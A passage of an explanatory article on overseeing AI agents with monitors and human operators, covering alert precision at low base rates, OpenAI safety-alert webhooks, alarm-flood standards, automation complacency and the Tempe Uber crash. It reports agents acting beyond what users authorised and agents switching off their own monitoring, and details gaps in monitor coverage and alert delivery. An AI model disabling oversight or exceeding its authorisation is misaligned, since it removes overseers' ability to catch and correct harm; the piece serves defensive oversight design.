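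The table's base rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption made for the calculation, because Anthropic hasn't published how often its agents attempt something harmful. The full filter's precision would be about 17% at a base rate of one in 1,000 and about 0.2% at one in 100,000. At the lower rate, the company would still need about 330 hours to review the alerts.

These error rates also come from a filter that blocks an action and usually has the agent try another approach, without involving a person. Using them as alert rates shows what would happen if every block went to an operator, which is not how Anthropic runs the filter.

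The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 harmful actions, of which the filter missed nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30% (95% confidence interval). The filter might therefore catch 91 of the 100 harmful actions or only 70, which matters a great deal to the people harmed. Precision barely changes across that range, staying between 1.7% and 2.2%. The false-alarm rate is more certain because it comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff.

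The 52 cases also exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee refused the action or where someone or something flagged it afterwards. Unnoticed actions may well be harder for a filter to detect too. On the other hand, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that the filter caught 89% of dangerous commands in an experiment with paid testers. The resulting miss rate of 11% is within the range that the 52 cases allow.

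An independent test gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested the filter on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim was clear but the limits of what the agent could touch were not. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 142 of the 253 actions went beyond what the user had authorised, and the filter let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions, or 20%.

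This is partly because the agent can edit some files without the filter checking. But even among the actions the filter did check, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and raised false alarms on 32% of the authorised ones. On these tasks, it was therefore no more likely to block an unauthorised action than an authorised one, which means its sensitivity (its ability to tell the two apart) was close to zero.

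Even so, 27 of the 49 blocks were correct, a precision of 55%. In the earlier calculation, the two-stage filter's precision was 2%, despite far better error rates. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, since more than half of the actions in the independent test were unauthorised. Anyone comparing monitors therefore needs the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to calculate precision at the base rate they expect in their own organisation.

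Waiting for more evidence before acting would also help. Under the assumptions in the table, an alert from the full filter raises the odds of harm about 200-fold, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 49. A second alert based on independent evidence would raise the chance of harm above 80%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes similar "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. With AI agents, independent evidence is hard to get. A second alert from the same model about the same session may only repeat the first alert's mistake, and waiting does not help if the agent's first action has already wiped the database.

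### The alarm and the operator as one system

The cost rule finds the best threshold for a monitor working alone, but it leaves out the operator, who has limited time to decide whether each alert is right. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated the alarm and the person as a single system of two imperfect detectors whose information partly overlaps. They showed mathematically that the pair doesn't perform best when the threshold is set, as it usually is, to give the alarm itself the best balance of hits and false alarms. The pair's performance depended heavily on how the threshold interacted with the way the person monitored, and they thought designers could make large gains by taking the operator's workload into account.

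A simple version of this effect occurs at the refund shop. An operator who spends five minutes on each alert can review 96 in an eight-hour day. At the current threshold, the monitor raises 300 alerts, so an operator who reviews 96 of them at random finds about 26 of the 100 wrongful refusals. At the low threshold, the monitor raises 1,222 alerts, and the operator finds about 7. At the high threshold, it raises only 72, so the operator reviews them all and finds 50.

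So with only one operator reviewing alerts, the threshold that was best for the monitor alone finds about half as many wrongful refusals as the high one. If the shop hired three more operators, the current threshold would be better again, because they could review all 300 alerts and find 80 wrongful refusals. A shop that sets its threshold and staffing separately is likely to get at least one of them wrong.

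Sorting the alerts by score would help too. If the operator reviewed the highest scores first, a low threshold would do no harm, and the operator would find about 57 wrongful refusals in 96 reviews. This only works if the monitor sends its score with each alert.

A good operator would also adjust to whether the monitor has raised an alert. After an alert, the odds are 220 to 80 that the refusal was proper, or about 3 to 1. After silence, they are 484 to 1. If the operator's own evidence is independent of the monitor's, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad for the operator, the operator should need about 176 times as much evidence to overturn a refusal after silence as after an alert. Earlier research described in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) suggests that people adjust in the right direction after an alarm, but by less than they should.

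The operator's evidence often isn't independent of the monitor's, though. Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, had people monitor a system together with an automated alarm while doing a tracking task. The person and the alarm received separate information in some conditions, and information that depended partly or wholly on the same source in others. The more the information overlapped, the worse the person and alarm together did at telling normal states from abnormal ones, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks. Elvers and Elrif thought the overlapping conditions were probably closer to real life. At the refund desk, an operator who checks an alert against the same "delivered" record that the monitor used adds very little new evidence.

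Some evidence counts against a high threshold. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), asked student pilots to keep a cursor on target while an imperfect alert warned them of approaching aircraft. In one experiment, the alert produced as many misses as false alarms. In the other, a lower threshold produced four false alarms for every miss, and the pilots judged conflicts with other aircraft more accurately and did better on the cursor task. Wickens and Colcombe saw a justification for accepting more false alarms, because alerts that often miss harm performance.

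But more than half of the aircraft in these experiments were on a conflicting course. Even with the lower threshold, 42 of 58 alerts were correct, a precision of 72%. By contrast, lowering the threshold on a monitor with 2% precision adds thousands of false alarms for every few extra harms it catches. The experiments give a reason not to set a threshold so high that operators can't rely on the absence of an alert, at least where harm is common. Wickens and Colcombe note that when hazards are rare, keeping misses low pushes the false-alarm rate up.

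### People who set thresholds

Many alert systems let users adjust the threshold, which helps only if users can choose a good one. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues tested this in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* with 72 engineering students who ran a simulated quality-control desk. A red or green signal marked each product as faulty or intact, and the students could adjust how readily it turned red. They knew the share of faulty products and the penalty for each kind of mistake. For any threshold they considered, one group also saw the hit rate and false-alarm rate, and another saw how likely a red signal and a green signal were to be right. A third group got no extra figures.

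All three groups set their thresholds badly, but the students who saw precision came closest to the best settings. They adjusted well when faults became more or less common. Nobody adjusted enough to changes in how bad each kind of mistake was. When false alarms became the worse mistake, the best threshold, measured as a likelihood ratio, rose nearly sixfold, while the students raised theirs by a factor of about 1.6 on average.

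The students knew the exact costs and fault rate, and got feedback after every product. A manager choosing a threshold for an AI monitor usually has none of this information, and may have to wait months to learn about a miss. It would be easy to show the manager the expected precision and daily number of alerts for each possible setting, using a range of guesses for the base rate. The experiment suggests that this would help the manager account for how rare harms are, but not for the costs of misses and false alarms, so someone should work out the cost ratio separately and write it down before anyone sets the threshold.

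## Delivering the alert to someone who can act

A score above the threshold helps only if the alert reaches someone who understands it and has the authority to act, while there is still time to prevent some of the harm.

Suppose the refund shop asks its agent one night to delete duplicate claims from the database. At 1:40 a.m. the agent starts deleting genuine claims too, at about five a minute, and at 2 a.m. a monitor raises an alert. If the alert wakes an operator who pauses the agent within ten minutes, the agent will delete at most about 50 more genuine claims, compared with about 1,800 if the alert goes to an inbox that nobody opens until 8 a.m.

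### From the monitor to the operator

The shop first needs severity levels, which determine how urgently an alert should interrupt someone. A monitor's score usually measures how likely harm is, so the shop also has to consider how bad the harm could get and how fast. A 30% chance that the agent is deleting open claims justifies a phone call at 2 a.m. A 90% chance that it is misspelling customers' names can wait until morning. The shop might use three levels:

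| Severity | Example | Who gets the alert, and how | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The agent is deleting open claims | Operator on call, by phone | Phone a second operator after 5 minutes; pause the agent after 10 |
| Medium | Refusals over missing parcels have tripled | Refund desk, on the work screen | Tell the desk manager after 2 hours |
| Low | Delivery times have changed slightly | Auditor, in a weekly list | No escalation |

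Sending alerts to a role, such as "operator on call", is safer than sending them to a named employee, who may be on holiday or have left. One person should hold that role at a time. If an alert goes to a group chat of ten people, each may assume another is dealing with it.

The employee who gave the agent its task knows best what the agent was supposed to do, but may also want the job finished. OpenAI's Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams investigate what the internal monitor flags, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*. A small shop has no such teams, but its operator could ask the employee what the task was and still make the decision alone.

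The message should be clear enough for a half-asleep person to act on. It should read "The refund agent has deleted 100 claims since 1:40, 90 of them still open, and is still running" rather than "Anomaly score 0.93", and ideally include a link to the deleted records and a button that pauses the agent.

Acknowledging an alert means confirming that a person has seen it. IEC 62682, an international alarm standard (IEC, 2022), separates this from dealing with the problem. An alarm starts as unacknowledged, moves through acknowledgement and response, and then returns to normal. The standard also covers the allowable response time. At the shop, the alert should stay open until someone has checked that the deletions have stopped.

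If an operator doesn't acknowledge the alert in time, it should go to someone else. Suppose each operator answers within five minutes 80% of the time. With one backup, the chance that somebody answers rises to 96%, and with two it rises to about 99%. These figures assume that each operator's chance of missing the alert is independent of the others'. If all three rely on the same phone app and the app is down, none of them will receive the alert.

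Whoever answers the alert also needs permission to pause the agent without asking anyone. Otherwise the decision falls to the operator's manager, who hears about the problem later. Because pausing a refund agent does little harm, the shop can follow Bainbridge's advice and have software pause it when no one responds.

### OpenAI's safety alerts

OpenAI offers alerts to companies that build agents by connecting their software to its models through its API. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and actions. It checks whether the agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly when it accesses or transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. It probably wouldn't check the refund agent's wrongful refusals, which involve none of these actions, but it does check actions like deleting the claims.

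If the shop's agent ran on this API, the alert would travel like this:

1. OpenAI sends a message of the type `safety.alert.created` to a web address that the shop has registered. Programmers call such an automatic message a webhook.
2. The shop's software verifies the signature, to make sure the message came from OpenAI, and confirms receipt.
3. The message contains an alert ID and no details, so the software uses that ID to fetch the full record. This requires a key for the same project with permission to read alerts.
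4. The software takes the request and response IDs from the record and looks for them in the shop's own files, to find out which task the alert concerns.
5. A person compares what the agent did with what the shop wanted, and checks what the agent has already changed.

Keeping the details out of the first message probably helps protect sensitive information, which then doesn't pass through every system that handles the webhook. But it also adds steps at which the shop can lose an alert. If the shop never stored OpenAI's IDs alongside its own tasks, step four fails and the operator learns only that something may have gone wrong somewhere. Fetching the record can also fail. OpenAI returns the same "not found" error for records that are missing, inaccessible or incomplete, so the shop can't tell from the error alone whether it used the wrong key.

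The full record also gives little detail. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists nine fields, none of which gives a severity level. One field assigns the alert to a category: potentially unintended data transfer, data access, destructive activity, or "other". The "reason" field is derived from that category. In OpenAI's example, an alert about potentially unintended data access has the reason "Potentially unintended data access." The reason is empty for customers with zero data retention, an arrangement that limits what OpenAI stores.

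So the shop has to judge the severity itself, for example by treating every "destructive activity" alert as high when the agent has access to the live database. It also has to write the useful part of the message from its own logs. People using OpenAI's agents in ChatGPT can get more help. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells them to open the findings, read the full explanation and compare it with what they intended. Some can then let the conversation continue. OpenAI advises anyone who can't decide to leave it stopped. Through the API, nobody can resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped.

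The monitor works asynchronously, so the agent may have already deleted the claims by the time the monitor flags a problem. Stopping the conversation doesn't restore them, so the shop would need a backup of its database.

A field called `request_paused` could easily mislead an operator. When it is true, OpenAI has registered a block on the request, but OpenAI warns that this doesn't confirm that execution stopped. The shop's own software might still be working through a list of deletions that the agent gave it earlier. OpenAI tells developers to stop sending out further actions when a block arrives, and not to retry the blocked work automatically. The second instruction matters because many programs treat an error as a temporary fault and try again, which here could restart the deletions.

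Whether the shop gets an alert at all depends on how its software calls the model:

| Type of request | Alert | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, using persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction | Yes | Possible |
| Responses API, using none of these | Yes | No |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

The features in the first row preserve the context of a conversation, so OpenAI can recognise and block its continuation. Registering a webhook doesn't turn on automatic stopping for the other requests. OpenAI's developer guide includes the second row in the monitoring, but its help page mentions only the first. A shop whose requests fall in the second row should therefore ask OpenAI whether they are monitored before relying on alerts.

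The shop can also miss alerts because of how its webhooks are set up. It has to register one for each API project, so a shop with three projects and one webhook would get no alerts about two of them. A ChatGPT or Codex workspace (Codex is OpenAI's coding agent) needs its own webhook, which only the workspace's owner can create.

OpenAI acknowledges that a flag doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed and that the monitor can miss problems, and it says developers should still require human approval for consequential actions. It also says the alerts don't provide a complete audit history. A manager who counts three alerts in a year therefore can't conclude that the monitor flagged only three things.

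### Alarm management in refineries and chemical plants

Refineries and chemical plants have decades of experience with too many alarms going to too few people. Much of their guidance is in three related documents. EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, is now in its fourth edition (EEMUA, 2024). ISA-18.2 is an American standard that builds on it. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) describes the third, IEC 62682, as ISA-18.2's sister document.

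*Lead process safety metrics*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), defines an alarm as indicating a problem that requires operator action. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calls for operators to have time to carry out their defined response before conditions at the plant get worse. By these standards, the refund shop's notice that delivery times have changed slightly isn't an alarm and belongs in a report.

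The guidance also limits how many alarms can be urgent. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, from a company that sells control systems, gives typical targets of about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. In a university thesis, Hills compared one company's alarm records with the standards and found that high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the recommended share. If a quarter or more of all alarms are "high priority", operators can't tell from the label which to deal with first.

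Emerson's table also includes limits on how many alarms each operator gets, and levels at which a plant should take action:

| Measure | Target | Take action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per hour | Under 12 | Above 18 |
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1–2 | Above 3 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 | Above 10 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Above 5% |

An alarm flood is a period when alarms come faster than the operator can manage. IChemE gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example, and considers the flood over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the EEMUA 191 benchmark is an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

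These targets rest largely on the practical experience of companies on the committees, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering. It reports that all three documents treat 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage in the long run. The targets are probably too high for AI oversight. At five minutes per alert, 12 an hour would fill the refund operator's entire shift. If reading a coding agent's record takes 20 minutes, one person can handle three alerts an hour and do nothing else.

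A serious accident involving an alarm flood occurred on 24 July 1994 at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes how a severe electrical storm disturbed several units. Afterwards, pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve had stuck shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The vessel overflowed through the pressure relief system into pipework for burning off waste gas, which couldn't handle the liquid. A pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour, which exploded about five hours after the storm first disturbed the plant.

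In the final 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. HSE found that the excessive number of alarms had made their response less effective, and that the screens gave no proper overview of the process. With one, an operator might have noticed that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving. HSE also blamed the explosion on poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had assessed properly, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

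IChemE's *Milford Haven incident summary* concludes that a plant should document the necessary response to each alarm and limit the total to what the operator can effectively monitor. Grouping related alerts helps limit the total. When the refund shop's new delivery firm changes what "delivered" means, that one change can trigger hundreds of alerts. The operator would do better with a single alert that refusals involving that firm have tripled.

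Even a well-delivered alarm doesn't guarantee the right response. HSE's *Control systems* says that an operator in a well-designed system is usually assumed to fail to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce that to one in 100, but no lower. These are planning figures, not measurements of people watching AI agents. If the one-in-ten figure held at the refund shop and the monitor caught 80% of harmful events, the operator would respond correctly to 72% of all harmful events. For harms where that isn't good enough, such as an agent deleting live data, the shop should have software pause the agent before alerting the operator.

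### Alerts that never arrive

An operator who receives no alerts can't tell whether the agent is behaving well or the alert system is broken. The web address may have changed, the key may have expired, or the phone number may belong to someone who has left the organization, and nobody finds out until an alert is needed.

According to OpenAI's *Webhooks*, OpenAI resends an alert if the customer's server doesn't confirm receipt within a few seconds, and keeps trying at growing intervals for up to 72 hours. If the shop's server fails on Friday at 6 p.m. and nobody repairs it until Tuesday, the alerts from Friday evening will be lost. Alerts that get through on a later attempt may be hours old.

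An alert can also be confirmed as received before any person has seen it. OpenAI recommends that the customer's server confirm receipt immediately and leave any substantial work to a background program. This prevents unnecessary repeat alerts, but it means OpenAI counts the alert as delivered before the shop has fetched the record or phoned anyone. If the background program then crashes, OpenAI has no reason to send the alert again. The shop therefore needs its own list of alerts received and a check that a person has acknowledged each one.

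Regular test alerts can find most of these faults. OpenAI advises customers to test that their receiver sends notifications to the right team. Wilson, in a guide for the webhook company Hookdeck, notes that OpenAI's dashboard can send a test event with sample data. This checks the connection, but sample data may not test the later steps, such as matching an alert to a task. A fuller test would start with a harmless event that the shop's own monitor should flag, and end when the operator on call presses "acknowledge". On average, a fault that begins at a random time goes unnoticed for three and a half days with a weekly test and 12 hours with a daily one. Checking whether the operator then makes the right decision requires a separate test.

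Between tests, the shop can use a heartbeat, a signal the monitor sends at regular intervals. The monitor might send one every minute to a separate system, which phones the operator if five minutes pass without one. The heartbeat should include how many decisions the monitor has read, because a monitor can be running and still receive no data. If the agent has decided 10,000 claims and the monitor has read only 6,000, something is wrong even though every heartbeat arrived on time.

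The agent itself can also stop an alert from arriving. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes OpenAI's October 2026 report that agents on routine tasks had switched off alerts or monitoring. Companies should therefore keep alert settings where the monitored agent can't change them. Process plants have a similar rule for their most important alarms. According to *Alarm system management procedures*, EEMUA 191 recommends that a safety-related alarm system be independent of the system that controls the process, unless the control system is also designated safety-related.

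For the refund shop, independence would mean running the monitor under a separate account and sending the heartbeat to a system the agent can't reach. This is harder when an agent works under an employee's login, as coding agents often do, because it can then change whatever that employee can. Requiring a second person to approve any change to the alert settings would solve that problem.

People sometimes have good reasons to switch off a safety function temporarily, such as during repairs. *Principles for alarm systems design* treats overrides, which disable individual shutdown actions, as potentially dangerous and says designers should consider them when designing operators' key displays. The refund shop could likewise list each muted alert on the operator's main screen, with the name of whoever muted it and the time it comes back on.

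## When no alert comes: complacency and missed failures

On an ordinary day, the refund monitor raises no alert about 9,700 of the agent's 10,000 decisions, and 20 of those are wrongful refusals. An operator who checked these unflagged cases at random would find one wrongful refusal per 485 cases on average, or about one every 40 hours at five minutes a case. After a full week of checking, the operator would still have a 37% chance of having found none.

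Checking an AI system when no alert has come takes time and hardly ever turns anything up, so operators come to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that all is well. They are usually right, but the monitor may have missed a harm, stopped working, or never been set up to detect that kind of harm. Operators who skip the checks rarely learn of a mistake, because a day with a missed harm looks like any other until a customer complains.

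A model that can report a danger may leave it out when given a narrower request. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four language models 64 invented radiology cases. Each described a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung. When asked for every significant finding, the models reported the second one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the second finding in only 8% of cases, and the best of the four, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so in 53%.

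These are no longer the strongest models, and one flagship model in Shin's wider set of seven mostly kept reporting the danger. Reading an agent's record also differs from reading a scan. Still, a monitor told to look for leaked data could easily miss a wrongful refusal that it would have reported if asked a broader question.

### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

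In an experiment published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step a second, for two hours. About once every 150 movements, it jumped two steps, and they had to report the jump. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written for research on tank crews, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. Later experiments found that at least half of the decline comes within the first 15 minutes.

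A 10% decline is fairly modest, and two other findings in the chapter matter more for someone overseeing an AI agent. People detect fewer signals, and do so more slowly, when signals are rare. They also do worse when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. Making an agent more accurate makes the operator's signals rarer, and making it faster adds harmless events.

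In many of these experiments, people became less willing to report a signal, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were, but their sensitivity didn't fall. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, where signals are hard to distinguish, events come quickly, or people have to hold information in memory. Comparing a stream of refusals with a policy and a delivery record looks more like those tasks than like watching a clock. But the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. In some experiments with as many as 36 sources to watch, performance hardly declined over several hours, although people missed signals throughout.

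Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured the effect of rarity in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a task resembling airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, the same base rate as the refund shop's.

Some of those misses happened because people pressed the wrong key. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. Wolfe's group replied that in harder searches, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers. The shop's operator can reopen a case closed in haste, but must first suspect a mistake.

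### Missing what the automation misses

Mackworth's observers had no automation to rely on, but the volunteers Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested in 1993 did. In a flight simulation, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system sometimes failed to correct a fault, and the volunteers had to notice and fix it themselves.

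For some volunteers, the system corrected faults at a constant rate, either 14 of every 16 or 9 of every 16. For others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. Volunteers using the constant system detected about 33% of its failures, while those using the variable system detected 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

The volunteers detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whichever way the reliability was set. They seem to have missed failures when they had other work because they gave the gauges less attention once the automation had become predictable. This is a problem for any company that adds "keep an eye on the agent" to an existing job. The experiment may even understate the problem, since a system that fails on 2 faults in 16 reminds people to look far more often than a good AI monitor would.

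In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit and respond to certain readings. Half also had an automated aid that told them when a response was due. The gauges were always correct, and the students knew it, but on a few occasions the aid failed to prompt them. On those occasions, the students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the students who had only the gauges.

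The aided students had the same information as everyone else, so these were omission errors in the strict sense. However, the experiment took place in a laboratory, and missing a reading didn't harm anyone.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

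| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The label keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software registers an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second, with no alert |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
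| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions every time it changed her label, so it never detected that she was crossing. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When the alert finally sounded, the car was about 12 feet from her.

Uber had chosen the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the operator was supposed to recognise the danger without help. Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic brakes while its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds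 before impact, and the automatic brakes alone would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

The operator told investigators that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's interface, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. But records showed that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. On the first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road, long enough for a car at the speed limit to travel about a third of a mile.

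She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Even if all of those trips had gone perfectly, they could have ruled out only a failure rate above about 4% per trip, at the usual 95% confidence level. A driver could easily take them as evidence of a much lower failure rate.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were the drug-impaired pedestrian's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight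 of vehicle testing.

Uber's managers made much the same mistake as the operator. Because nobody had reported a problem, they rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras pointed at their operators. About five months before the crash, they had also cut the crew from two people to one. The operator had never received a reprimand and had won a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

### When is it a mistake not to check?

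Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that missing a failure doesn't prove someone was complacent. People monitoring several things can look at only one at a time, so even someone who divides attention optimally will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to determine how often an optimal observer would have checked and show that the person checked less often. The detection rates from the 1993 experiment can't establish whether people were complacent, because they don't measure how often people checked.

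Costs help determine how often an optimal observer would check. Let p be the chance that an unflagged case hides a harm, L the loss if nobody finds it, and c the cost of a check. If a check always finds the harm, checking pays when:

p × L > c

Suppose a company's AI agent edits customer accounts, each edit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing undetected harm, and checking an edit takes $2 of an operator's time. Checking is worthwhile only for someone who would lose more than $20,000 from the harm. An operator who would lose $10,000, perhaps through a missed bonus and a spell out of work, saves an expected $1 per check, which isn't worth $2 of effort. The company would lose $1 million, so each check saves it an expected $100 and it should want every edit checked.

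The operator is therefore behaving optimally by one standard and complacently by the other. Calling the operator careless wouldn't change the incentives. The company would have to make checks take less time or effort, or give the operator more reason to do them.

Experience won't correct the operator's estimate of p either. Someone who checked 1,000 edits would have a 90% chance of finding nothing, and could reasonably conclude that the agent never makes this mistake.

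Some evidence supports Moray and Inagaki. If people in vigilance experiments become less willing to report signals because they have learned how rare signals are, part of the decline in detection is a sensible adjustment. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied an optimal observer model to existing data from a flight simulation in which one task was automated. In this model, the best pattern of checking was the same however reliable the automation was. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently than the model's optimum, which looks like complacency, but they became more efficient over time, when complacency should have made them less so.

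Attention researchers have two good replies. First, later experiments did record what people looked at. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review cites studies in which people with reliable automation looked less often at the information they needed to verify it. Second, the Tempe case clearly meets Moray and Inagaki's standard, because no sensible monitoring strategy would include looking away for 26.5 seconds when a driver may have only two to four seconds to react.

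The other reply is that people can look at something without noticing it, so the number of checks is a poor measure of attention. Shin describes an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had added, though many had looked straight at it. In a clinical example, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning while assessing whether the patient had a melanoma.

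The formula therefore needs another term, q, for the chance that a check finds a harm that is there:

p × q × L > c

At a q of 10%, each check is still worth $10 to the company, but at 1% it is worth only $1, which is less than it costs. According to Gaube and colleagues, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of identifying them, and whether the available interventions work. A company that demands more checks without asking what the operator can see in each one may get more clicks without catching more errors.

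Checking as often as the company wants may also lower q. An operator who examined 96 edits a day would come across a real harm about once every 104 working days. Few people could keep checking carefully for five months without finding anything, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that many would miss the harm when it appeared.

### Why a better monitor can leave more harm undetected

If people check less as automation improves, a better monitor can lead to more harmful events going undetected. Suppose a monitor catches 80 of 100 harmful events, and an operator who knows it misses some events finds 17 of the other 20, so three go undetected. The company then buys a monitor that catches 95 of 100. The operator checks less and finds only one of the other five, so four go undetected.

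Those numbers are invented, but the cockpit experiment with the students provides real data for a rough calculation. Students without the aid responded correctly 97% of the time, while students with it responded correctly 59% of the time when it failed to prompt them. If students with the aid had responded correctly to every proper prompt, it would have had to catch about 93% of events for them to match the students without it.

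The refund shop should still keep its monitor. Without one, an operator could open only 96 of the day's 10,000 claims and would find about one of the 100 wrongful refusals. For rare harms at this scale, even a mediocre monitor does better than an unaided person. But the shop can't count on the operator to catch most of what the monitor misses. If its safety case assumes that the monitor catches 80% and the operator catches 80% of the rest, the shop should test the second figure before relying on it.

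Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of the experiments concerned decisions made with AI advice, so they are better evidence about approving an AI's proposals than about noticing a failure when no alert comes. They are still a reason not to assume that adding a person to a very good system will improve it.

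A monitor's accuracy can also mislead an operator if it was measured on a fixed list of hazards. A monitor might catch 99% of the data leaks and unauthorised deletions on its list, and so earn the operator's trust, but never report a wrongful refusal, which isn't on the list. Shin warns that two failures can compound: the model leaves out a danger it could have reported, and the operator, who trusts the model, doesn't look for it.

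### Loss of skill

These problems can all arise within an hour, but Bainbridge also warned of a slower one, in which operators lose the skills they no longer use but need most when the automation fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*).

In their account, a person who hands work to an agent has fewer chances to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and learn the job. The person's judgement weakens, or in a newcomer may never develop, and the person falls back on shortcuts. For instance, experienced programmers overseeing coding agents have trusted an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests.

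Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are even harder to oversee. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar decline, in which reviewers stop maintaining their own understanding of a task and may eventually lose the knowledge needed to oversee it. It warns that this can happen unnoticed long before they miss any particular failure.

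*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and some steps in its argument have much better evidence than others. Laboratory studies have measured the short-term effect well, showing that people using automation miss failures they would otherwise have caught. The evidence for lasting effects is thinner. It includes programmers' reports about their own attention, and recordings showing reduced connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those recordings concern essay writing rather than overseeing an agent, and they don't measure skill.

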